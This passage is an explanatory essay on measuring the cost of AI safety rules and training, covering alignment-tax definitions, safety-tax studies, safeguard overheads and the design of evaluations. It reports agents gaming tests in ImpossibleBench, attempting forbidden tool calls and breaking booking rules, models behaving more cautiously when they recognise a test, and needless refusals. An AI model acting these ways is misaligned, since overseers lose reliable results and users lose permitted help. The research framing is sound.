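Task counts also make losses hard to compare across tests. Suppose a safety rule lowers an agent's score by five points on both a coding benchmark and a customer-service benchmark. If doubling the agent's computation adds five points in coding but twenty in customer service, the agent needs 100% more computation to regain its coding score but only about 19% more to regain its customer-service score. For a company that pays for computation, the coding loss is about five times as large. Computation also has a price and takes time, so the company can weigh it against a salary or a deadline.

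### Three alignment taxes

AI researchers often call the cost of making a system safe an *alignment tax*. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, defined it broadly as any additional cost of aligning an AI system, and separated three kinds:

- A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model.
- A *development tax* is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computation and payments for human feedback.
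- A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to turn a newly trained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

Jan Leike, who then led a safety team at OpenAI, gave rough figures for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. He put its development tax at perhaps 5% to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The work took about nine months, though by 2022 the team could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing code and data. The developer bears the development tax and the delay once per model, whereas a performance tax affects users on every task.

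Researchers had usually measured the performance tax in benchmark points. Leike suggested measuring it by the extra computation the aligned model needs at inference time to match the unaligned model's performance. If it needs T% more, the tax, or *compute-equivalent cost*, is T%.

One way to spend extra computation is *best-of-n*, where the model makes n attempts and the user keeps the best. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100%. Leike's other example was a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, for which the post gives a tax of 40%. A reader pointed out that those tasks would have taken one attempt anyway. Out of 100 tasks, 90 take one attempt and 10 take four, which makes 130 attempts instead of 100, so the tax is 30%. In general, best-of-n on a share s of tasks costs

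$$\text{extra computation}=s\,(n-1).$$

The 40% figure would be right if the model tried every task once, threw away the poor results on a tenth of them, and then made four new attempts at each of those tasks. Neither figure includes the computation needed to pick the best attempt.

### What the rules cost the office

Without a rule, a perfect office agent closes 10 tickets in an hour. The budget rule in condition B lowers its rate to 8 an hour, so 10 tickets take an hour and a quarter. Under the ban in condition C, they take two hours. If the agent uses computation at a steady rate, the extra computation is also 25% and 100%. (This is the input-oriented approach from "Scoring an agent against a frontier", which fixes the result and compares the resources.)

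| Condition | Perfect agent: hours to close 10 tickets | Extra | Company's agent: hours to close 9 tickets | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no rule | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| B: at most 1 risky act an hour | 1.25 | 25% | 1.5 | 50% |
| C: no risky acts | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |

The perfect agent's extra time depends only on the rule and equals the reciprocal of the metatechnology ratio, minus one. A ratio of 0.8 gives 1/0.8 − 1 = 25%. The company's agent needs 50% more time in condition B because its efficiency within the rule also falls, from 0.9 to 0.75. The rule multiplies its time by 1.25 and the lower efficiency multiplies it by 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, for a total of 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5. Under the ban, its efficiency is the same as without a rule, so all of its extra time comes from the rule.

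These figures treat the allowance in condition B as a rate. An agent that works an extra quarter of an hour is allowed an extra quarter of a risky act, so closing the 10 tickets involves 1.25 risky acts on average. If the company instead allows one risky act in total, the agent does best by using the standard procedure for an hour, which closes 8 tickets and uses up the allowance, and then closing the other two carefully in 0.4 hours. This takes 1.4 hours in total, so the cost is 40%.

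The gap between a rate allowance and a fixed total widens as the job grows. For 100 tickets, a rate allowance still adds 25% to the time needed. With one risky act allowed in total, the agent closes 8 tickets in the first hour and needs another 18.4 hours for the remaining 92. The total of 19.4 hours is 94% longer than the 10 hours needed without a rule. On a large enough job, a fixed total therefore slows the agent almost as much as a ban. An evaluator who lets an agent make up lost output by working longer has to state whether the allowance is a rate or a fixed total.

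A rule can also increase time and money by different percentages. The table assumes that the agent always uses $4 of computation an hour. In the example from "Comparing agents that work under different rules", a perfect agent under the ban closes 5 tickets an hour on that budget and 4 an hour on half of it. On the lower budget, 10 tickets take 2.5 hours and cost $5, compared with one hour and $4 without a rule. The ban therefore increases the time by 150% but the money spent by 25%. If the tickets can wait, or the company can split them among several slow agents, the lower budget is the better choice.

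### When more computation cannot make up the loss

Suppose a rule cuts an agent's completion rate from 75% to 50%. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing any task on each attempt, and someone can recognise a success, two attempts per task bring the rate back to 1 − 0.5² = 75%, so the compute-equivalent cost is 100%. But if the agent completes the same half of the tasks every time and fails the rest, more attempts won't raise the completion rate.

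A rule can have the same effect on a perfect agent. If it leaves 20 of 100 tasks with no permitted solution, the agent can never complete more than 80. A total allowance can also limit how much the agent completes. If the office lost its careful procedure, an allowance of one risky act would limit the agent to 8 tickets, however long it worked. More computation may also stop helping when the work has to wait for something else, such as a person's approval of each step.

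In all these cases the compute-equivalent cost is infinite, so a company can learn little from it about how much it has lost. It is more useful to report the share of tasks the agent can no longer complete and the extra computation it needs for the rest.

### Three formal definitions

In 2026, several papers gave the alignment tax a formal definition. The simplest is a benchmark score before safety training minus the score afterwards, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, change any negative result to zero, so a model that improves has no tax:

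$$\text{tax}=S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\text{tax}=[\,S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}\,]_+ .$$

Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) fixes a safety target, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, and then measures what it takes to bring a model to that target. One version measures the capability lost in the process, either in benchmark points or as the equivalent amount of training computation. The training-computation figure differs from Leike's measure because a developer trains a model once but runs extra attempts on every task.

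Canale's own experiments measured training effort instead, which is closer to a development tax. For a family of small text classifiers, the computation needed to keep the attack success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the model's size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much computation. In tests on Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.48 for correcting risky stated intentions and about zero for correcting false answers. The results for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were inconclusive. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

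Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, published in March, defines the tax geometrically. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which one can treat as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving these points in one direction makes the model safer, and that other directions improve particular abilities. The *tax rate* is

$$\tau=\lVert P_C\,v^*\rVert^2 ,$$

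where v\* is the safety direction, with length 1, and P_C v\* is the part of it that lies within the space spanned by the ability directions. The rate is 0 if safety is at right angles to every ability and 1 if it lies entirely within their space. If safety training can move the points by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves every ability unchanged is

$$B\sqrt{1-\tau} .$$

With a single ability at an angle of 60° to safety, τ is 0.25, and the model can achieve 87% of the largest possible safety gain without reducing that ability.

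An angle of 120° also gives a τ of 0.25, but moving straight towards safety then reduces the ability by as much as it improves it at 60°. Squaring removes the sign, so τ measures how closely safety and ability are connected, not whether safety training will help or harm the ability. Young interprets a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a loss of capability. With one ability, that is true only if the two directions are opposite. If they are the same, safety and ability improve together.

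The theory also assumes that changes are small and that average behaviour matters more than behaviour under attack. It takes the safety direction as given, so a model could have a low tax rate for a direction that doesn't capture what people mean by safety. Young offers no experiments but makes a testable prediction about how the overlap between safety and ability will change as models grow. Some overlap arises only because a model packs many unrelated features into limited space, and this should shrink. Young expects overlap that comes from the tasks themselves to remain. For example, persuasion and manipulation both depend on predicting what a reader believes.

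### A stricter target or a worse method?

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B to refuse harmful requests, using two sets of examples. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning, while DirectRefusal contains a short fixed thought followed by a refusal.

| Safety training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 60.4% |
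| SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The tax, measured as the reasoning score before safety training minus the score after, is 7 points for SafeChain and 31 for DirectRefusal. But DirectRefusal also removed twice as many harmful answers. It may be a worse method, or it may have reduced reasoning more because it reached a much stricter safety target. It also lost more points per harmful answer removed (0.52 against 0.24), but that doesn't show it is the worse method, because each further gain in safety normally reduces reasoning more than the last. A fair comparison would require training the model with each method until both reached the same rate of harmful answers.

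Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that safety examples written by another model damage a model's reasoning because the style is unfamiliar. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, they had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training it on them. With one dataset, R1-ACT, the original and rewritten examples led to the same average safety score, 98.4%. The model's reasoning accuracy was 57.8% before training and fell to 21.1% with the original examples and 42.3% with the rewritten ones.

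At least 21.2 of the 36.7 points lost with the original examples were due to the method, since a better method reached the same safety score without losing them. This model had to lose at most the other 15.5 points to reach that score, and a still better method might reduce that loss. The researchers capped each answer at 5,000 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the model could regain by reasoning for longer.

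With DirectRefusal, rewriting raised accuracy from 18.5% to 48.7%, but the safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. Some of this seemingly even better result may therefore have come from a less strict safety requirement.

Safety training can also weaken a model's reasoning without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The eight-point drop therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a model must lose to become safer.

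More recent work suggests that much of the loss in general ability from safety training is avoidable, although Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to forgetting, as safety training overwrites what the model learned earlier. They reduce it by removing the part of each update that would interfere with general abilities. Niu, Xiao and colleagues use a similar idea in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025). Most of their losses on general benchmarks were within 1%, and the worst was 2.67%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities from adding synthetic documents to a model's initial training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should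 measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

Some researchers also use "safety tax" to mean needless caution. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) defines it as how much more often models refuse sensitive questions about a country's culture than harmless ones. The difference averaged 11.5 percentage points (23.9% against 12.4%) and was not reliably smaller in larger models. Because this figure doesn't measure lost reasoning, it isn't comparable with the others.

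### Negative taxes

Safety training sometimes raises scores. The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The leading AI companies adopted the method largely because it makes models more useful. Leike reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Measured in computation, that is a very large negative tax. The effect may depend on model size, since Canale cites work that found a gain for models with 13 and 52 billion parameters but a loss for those below about 10 billion.

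Several readers of the essay objected to the term. One argued that the lowest possible tax is zero, because the model would probably have become even more capable if raters had ignored harm and rewarded only helpfulness. Another would count money spent on alignment as a tax whenever spending it another way would have improved capability more. A third noted that alignment research might make AI more useful on average even if a safe advanced system remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

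The readers' first objection is consistent with the result that restricting an agent's options cannot raise the best performance it could achieve. A before-and-after test can still show a gain, because neither model has to be close to that best. Suppose a weak office agent closes 6 tickets an hour without a rule. The company trains it to obey the budget rule, and the training also teaches it to read tickets more carefully, so it closes 7.5. The before-minus-after tax is −1.5 tickets an hour, but the rule cost is still 2. The agent could have used the improved policy without the rule too, and the same lessons without the rule might have brought it to 9 tickets an hour or more.

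*SAVeR²* illustrates the problem. The method raised average safety scores greatly for all three of the smaller models tested, and average general ability hardly changed:

| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

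Sun, Liu and colleagues write that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. But they also trained the models on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks at the same time, and the small gains may have come from that training. A fairer baseline would be the same model after the same reasoning training without the safety part. A loss on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, is also not visible in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on that test, and its small gains on three others added up to less than half of that loss.

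### Cheaper computation

Even a large compute-equivalent cost may soon amount to little money. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

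If the office's computing costs fell 13-fold in a year, closing 10 tickets would cost 31 cents instead of $4 without the ban, and 62 cents instead of $8 with it. The extra cost of the ban would fall from $4 to 31 cents, but it would still be 100% of the cost without the ban. That percentage changes only if prices fall at different rates with and without the ban, or if a new model or method needs proportionally less extra computation to follow it.

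At this rate, prices halve in a little over three months. A company working under the ban would then pay what an unrestricted company pays today, but the unrestricted company would by then pay half as much. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another provider. The tax matters much less when the work is a small part of a larger budget. If using AI for alignment research cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to only 11%.

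The 13-fold figure comes from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, which Roodman and Bye call an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but at less than 5-fold a year two years later.

The price of human work does not fall nearly this fast. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve some of the agent's actions, at a cost of $2 for every 10 tickets. When the computation for those tickets costs $4, the approvals add 50% to that cost. A year later, when the computation costs 31 cents, the approvals add about 650%, although they still cost $2.

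## Designing a test that isolates the effect of a rule

To measure how much a rule hinders an agent, whether in tickets, hours or dollars, a company has to compare the agent's work with and without the rule. The measured effect will also include the effects of anything else that differs between the two runs. An evaluator can separate several of these effects by running the agent in three conditions instead of two.

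### No rule, rule stated, rule enforced

The evaluator runs the same agent three times with the same tickets, tools, hours and computing budget, starting each run from a fresh copy of the ticket system. In the first run, nothing limits risky acts. In the second, the agent's instructions allow at most one risky act an hour, but the ticket system doesn't enforce the limit. In the third, the instructions are the same, and the ticket system blocks every risky act after the first in each hour. Suppose the results are as follows.

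| Condition | Tickets closed per hour | Risky acts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 9 | 3 |
| Rule stated | 6 | 1 |
| Rule enforced | 7 | 1 |

The first two rows are conditions A and B. With enforcement, the agent recovers one of the three lost tickets. A compliant agent has the same options in both of the last two rows, so this agent probably lost that ticket because it was checking its own compliance, for example by stopping to count its risky acts.

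The remaining drop, from 9 tickets to 7, comes from losing the forbidden options. It equals the drop in the best attainable result, from 10 without the rule to 8 with the rule enforced, only because this agent falls one ticket short of the best in both cases. An evaluator who doesn't know those best results can measure this agent's loss but can't tell how much a perfect agent would have lost.

Enforcement can also lower the score. An agent might close 8.5 tickets with two risky acts when the rule is only in its instructions, but close 7 when the system enforces the rule. Most of that drop is work the agent had gained by breaking the rule. If an agent is reckless with some tickets and overcautious with others, the two effects can cancel out and leave the scores equal, so the evaluator should count risky acts in every condition.

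When the system blocks violations, the count should include attempts, because completed violations are zero by design and an agent that attempts them is safe only while the block works. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model asked to transfer $2,000 despite a $1,000 limit. The model refused when it had no tools, but when it had a transfer tool, it tried to send the full amount and the system blocked it. In one group of tests, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden calls 82% of the time.

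### What else changes along with the rule

A rule's text can affect the agent's work even if the rule forbids nothing the agent would have done. It makes the prompt longer, and it may contain a useful hint, such as "look up the account before changing it". One remedy is to pad the no-rule instructions with irrelevant text of the same length, though this doesn't deal with hints. Another is to add a fourth condition, in which the system enforces the rule but the instructions don't mention it. If the agent closes 7.3 tickets in this condition and 7 when it can also read the rule, the text reduces its output by a net 0.3 tickets. The true reduction may be larger, because an agent that doesn't know the rule wastes time on requests that the system refuses.

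The wording of a rule also affects how often agents follow it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. It compared four versions of the instructions. With the two loosest versions, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of tasks. With the strictest, which told them to stop and report flawed tests, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Performance on the original, solvable tasks did not differ statistically significantly across the four versions. A test of one wording is therefore weak evidence of how well agents would comply with another.

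Enforcement should block only the actions the rule forbids. Zhong and colleagues told agents not to edit the tests, and tried two ways of preventing it. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also reduced performance on ordinary tasks, because agents could no longer read the tests for legitimate reasons. Read-only access prevented editing and restored ordinary performance, although agents could still cheat in other ways. An evaluator who enforced a ban on editing the tests by hiding them would wrongly attribute the drop in ordinary performance to the ban.

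Enforcing a rule can also give the agent extra information. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents projects in which each step had to be done exactly once and in a valid order. They varied only how the agent learned which steps it could take. The table shows the share of 128 ten-step projects that Qwen3-235B, an open model, completed without error.

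| What the agent received | Without step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and the conversation so far | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, and a block on forbidden steps | 98% | 95% |

The agent without reasoning gained 46 points with the instructions and another 14 with the block. Comparing only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute all 60 points to enforcement.

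The program that runs the agent can bias the comparison. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with a rule for when to stop searching. In the runs where the rule was stated, the program could recover from badly formatted replies. In the earlier runs, which had no rule or enforced it, the program could not, and 2–3% of replies were lost to format failures and another 2% to truncation. Many of the effects an evaluator wants to measure are no larger than these losses, so all conditions should use the same program.

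Some rules can't be tested in an enforced condition because program code can't enforce them. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of three agent benchmarks and found that ordinary code could enforce 93 of 126. The others included rules about tone and about not inventing information. They also reviewed 80 safety benchmarks and found that 85% stated no rules precise enough to check. An evaluator using one of those benchmarks would have to write the rules before measuring how much they reduce efficiency.

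### Matched tests of safeguards

Most published comparisons cover only the second and third conditions. A popular setting is the airline part of τ²-bench, where an agent handles customers' bookings under the airline's written rules. The booking tools carry out changes even when the rules forbid them, such as cancelling a ticket that isn't eligible for cancellation. Three teams added checks that block such changes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran the same program with and without four checks, and the other two teams made similar comparisons.

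| Study | Model | Tasks | Success, rules stated | Success, rules also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Airline | 39% | 54% |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4o | Airline | 36% | 48% |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Airline | 68% | 70% |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5 | In-car assistant | 59% | 72% |
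| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Medical records | 59% | 67% |

The benefit of blocking forbidden changes depends on how often an agent would otherwise break the rules. GPT-4o violated an enforceable airline rule in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%, while a smaller Qwen model that rarely attempted forbidden changes gained nothing from the block. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested.

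None of these gains means that the airline's rules help agents achieve their goals. The benchmark checks whether the bookings end up in the right state, and a forbidden change makes them wrong, so breaking a rule counts as failure, much as it does in Completion under Policy. Nobody ran the agents without the rules, and even if someone had, this scoring would not have shown what the agents gained. To measure the rules' effect, an evaluator would need a second score for whether the customer got what they asked for, even if the rules forbade it.

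The medical benchmark avoids this problem because Hong and colleagues added the rules themselves and kept the original measure of success. They suggest that success rose because a blocked agent receives an explanation and can try a safer method. However, the size of the increase depends on which tools are used for comparison. Without enforcement, the agent succeeded on 64% of tasks with the benchmark's original general-purpose tools and 59% with eight specialised tools. With enforcement it succeeded on 67%, a significant improvement over the specialised tools but not over the general-purpose ones. Enforcement also added required fields to six of the eight specialised tools, which may have affected the agent's work.

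A faulty check can block correct actions and lower an agent's success rate. In the airline test, Reddy and colleagues found that one check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while another was right only 5% of the time. On a different benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had a model judge whether each action was due and blocked actions based on its judgments. For the smaller agent, this blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct, and success fell from 63% to 55%. Faulty enforcement caused this drop, so an evaluator should not count it as an effect of the rule itself.

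*AgentGuard* (2026), a safeguard for coding agents, reports benefits and losses separately. Three reviewers compared 300 guarded runs with runs by an unguarded agent. The safeguard prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, 100 of which lost no legitimate work. Across all 300 runs, 55 lost some legitimate work. The average cost per run rose by only 2.5%, from $0.158 to $0.162, but this may make the safeguard look more efficient than it is, since an agent that gives up early uses less computation.

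### Costs of a safeguard in production

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic safeguard for models that serve the public, in which smaller models screen conversations and block dangerous content. A prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Compared with the model alone, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations and used 23.7% more computation. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations, so chance could easily move the estimate by 0.2 points either way. The refusal rate rose by more than this average for harmless questions about chemistry.

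Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four later designs.

| System | Extra computation, relative to the previous generation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, costly one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 0.050% |

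The production version starts with a check on the protected model's internal activity that uses very little compute, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more. If the previous generation added roughly the 23.7% compute overhead reported in 2025, the production version adds less than 1%. This conversion is rough because the two papers describe somewhat different systems.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the production version's refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which a system processes real traffic without acting on its decisions. This is a convenient paired design, because every conversation has a result both with and without the safeguard. However, it doesn't show how users would respond to a refusal, and the rate includes any refusals that were justified. The computing figure isn't a compute-equivalent cost, because extra computation won't produce an answer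 to a question the system refuses.

Another possible comparison is between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Running both on the same harmless tasks would show how much useful work the stronger safeguards prevent.

### Repeated runs and paired intervals

An agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so a single run in each condition says little. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of hourly results in two conditions, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same tickets, the standard error of the average difference over n hours is

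$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}} .$$

Suppose both standard deviations are 2 tickets and the evaluator runs 100 hours in each condition. With different tickets in each condition, the correlation ρ is zero and the standard error is 0.28 tickets. With the same tickets and a ρ of 0.75, the standard error falls to 0.14. Without pairing, the evaluator would need four times as many hours to get the same precision.

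Repeating the same tasks makes an estimate more precise only up to a point, after which the test needs more tasks. Reddy and colleagues first ran 50 tasks five times each in both conditions and estimated a gain of 12.4 points, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 21.2. They then ran the same tasks fifteen times each and got 12.3 points, with an interval from 4.1 to 21.3. The interval hardly changed because they calculated it by resampling whole tasks, and there were still only 50. Treating all 750 runs in each condition as independent would have given an interval of roughly 7.5 to 17.1, which is too narrow for a claim about airline tasks in general.

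With GPT-4o, Hong and colleagues found a similar gain of 12 percentage points (24 completed airline tasks compared with 18), but it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). They ran each task once per condition and used McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two conditions gave different results. A test this small could also miss a serious loss, so an evaluator should not treat "no significant difference" as evidence that a safeguard doesn't reduce task completion.

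Reddy and colleagues also found that success rose by 19.2 points on the 26 tasks where a check blocked something and by 5.0 points on the other 24, where the interval included zero. A clear change on those 24 tasks would have suggested that something other than the blocks differed between the conditions. Sorting the tasks before the test by whether they give the agent an incentive to break a rule would be even better, because the blocks depend on what the agent happens to do.

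### Violations too rare to see

If an agent breaks a rule in one run out of a thousand, 100 runs have only a 10% chance of including a violation. When an evaluator sees no violations in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true violation rate is about 3/n, or 3% for 100 runs.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, propose searching for rare violations instead of waiting for them to occur. A language model chooses each token at random from a set of probabilities, so its possible runs form a tree. Their method, BOA, explores many branches and follows the more dangerous ones further. It ignores runs whose probability is too low relative to a typical run of the same length. Its *safety score* is

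$$S=\frac{\sum_{r\in T,\ r\ \text{safe}}\Pr(r)}{\sum_{r\in T}\Pr(r)},$$

where T is the set of runs above the probability threshold. A score of 0.9 means that 90% of their combined probability belongs to safe runs.

The experiment covered four open models and 72 prompts. Some prompts had looked safe for all four models in the ordinary test, where each model always chose its most likely next token. On those prompts, Llama-3.1 70B had an average safety score of 0.88, so the ordinary test had missed some unsafe behaviour. The search took an average of two to six minutes per prompt, depending on the model.

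These scores are hard to interpret as violation rates. The definition weights runs by probability, but the description of the experiments calls the score the fraction of explored runs that were safe. Because the search favours dangerous branches, an unweighted fraction would make the agent look less safe than it is. The experiments also compare BOA with one run per prompt, so they don't show whether it finds more violations than repeated sampling would with the same computation. BOA needs the model's token probabilities, so an outside evaluator usually can't use it on a closed model.

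When the evaluator knows which situations are dangerous, it is simpler to test them more often and correct for the imbalance. Suppose 1% of tickets concern frozen accounts, and the agent commits a violation on 5% of those and on no others. A random sample of 400 tickets would contain 0.2 violations on average. A sample with 300 frozen-account tickets would contain 15 on average, and multiplying the 5% rate by the 1% share gives the overall rate of 0.05%. This works only for dangers the evaluator has thought of.

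### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave better when it suspects someone is testing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise the tests from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

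A prominent safety rule may itself make the agent suspect a test, so recognizing the test is unlikely to change the results equally in all three conditions. Its effect would then not cancel out of the differences between them. The agent might be unusually cautious in the stated condition, and the evaluator would overestimate the work lost to the rule and underestimate the violations.

*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution. An evaluator also cannot use a single number to correct for a model recognising that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues,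 2026) studied 37 open models and found that the ability to detect a test was only weakly related to most measures of how detection affected behaviour.

Making the test resemble ordinary work is a more promising approach. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as it did in real use. Predicted rates of misbehaviour were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, although one was too low by a factor of 21.

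Agents need working tools as well as realistic messages, but live tools could do real damage. For coding agents, the same researchers gave another model access to the original run, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls, and had it imitate the tools. A model that tried to tell the real runs from the simulated ones did no better than chance. The company could replay last month's tickets this way under all three conditions.

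### When the estimated best results are wrong

To calculate how much a rule lowers the best attainable results, an evaluator usually has to estimate those results from the best agents tested. Suppose those agents close 9.8 tickets an hour without the rule and 7.2 with it, when the best attainable rates are 10 and 8.

| Measure | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule cost | 2 tickets | 2.6 tickets |
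| Metatechnology ratio | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The company's agent: efficiency within the rule | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The error makes some of the agent's inefficiency look like an effect of the rule. The ratio is too low because the best agent reaches 98% of what is possible without the rule but only 90% with it. This could easily happen if developers have trained all the agents for unrestricted work. If the best agents reached the same percentage of what is possible in both conditions, the ratio would be correct even though both estimated frontiers were too low.

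Luck causes an error in the opposite direction. If ten agents are equally good and each average has a standard error of 0.2 tickets, the highest average will be about 0.3 tickets too high. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of the runs to choose the best agent and the other half to estimate its result.

Counting every compliant result, including those from tests without the rule or under a stricter one, makes the estimate of the best performance under the rule more accurate. The evaluator still needs upper limits to know how far off the estimates could be. Suppose the minimum handling time per ticket limits any agent to 10.4 tickets an hour without the rule and 8.4 with it. The rule then lowers the best possible rate by between 9.8 − 8.4 = 1.4 and 10.4 − 7.2 = 3.2 tickets an hour, and the evaluator should publish that range instead of a single figure of 2.6.

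### A set of measures to report

The following set combines the methods described so far. It is not an adopted standard. The figures for the office use the true best results.

| Measure | B: at most 1 risky act an hour | C: no risky acts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks still achievable in the same time | 80% | 50% | Proof of which tasks are possible under the rule, or the best attainable results |
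| Rule cost | 2 tickets an hour | 5 tickets an hour | The best attainable results with and without the rule, at equal resources |
| Efficiency within the rule | 0.75 | 0.90 | The restricted best, and an agent that complies |
| Positive-part violation | 0 | 0 | A full count of risky acts over periods fixed in advance |
| Effect of slightly loosening the rule | ⅔ of a ticket per extra risky act | 3 tickets per extra risky act | The best attainable results at the current limit and a slightly higher one |
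| Compute-equivalent cost for the company's agent | 50% | 100% | Runs with more computation until the agent matches its result without the rule |

The first measure depends on the time limit. With unlimited time, the careful procedure could close every ticket, so the share closed would be 100% in both conditions. The compute-equivalent costs assume that the allowance in condition B grows with the hours worked.

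If the agent exceeds its limit, the evaluator should report the agent's goal value instead of its efficiency within the rule. If no amount of computation restores the earlier result, the last row should show the best result the agent reached and how much computation it used.

The effect of loosening a rule is probably the hardest of these to measure. In condition B, raising the limit from 1 to 1.2 risky acts adds only 0.13 tickets an hour to the best attainable result. With the paired test described earlier, a gain that small would need about 450 hours in each condition to be twice its standard error. Raising the limit to 2 adds 0.67 tickets an hour, which would need only 18 hours in each condition. The larger step gives the right gain per extra risky act here, but in a less familiar task it could miss a point where that rate changes abruptly. These calculations assume that the agent makes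 the best use of the extra allowance.

A small test can reveal little about the effect of loosening a rule. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) compared five levels of strictness over 225 runs, 45 at each level. The three loosest levels prevented no violations and had a success rate of 35.6%. The next level had a success rate of 13.3% and the strictest 6.7%. Moving from the strictest level to the next therefore doubled the success rate, but only from three successes to six.
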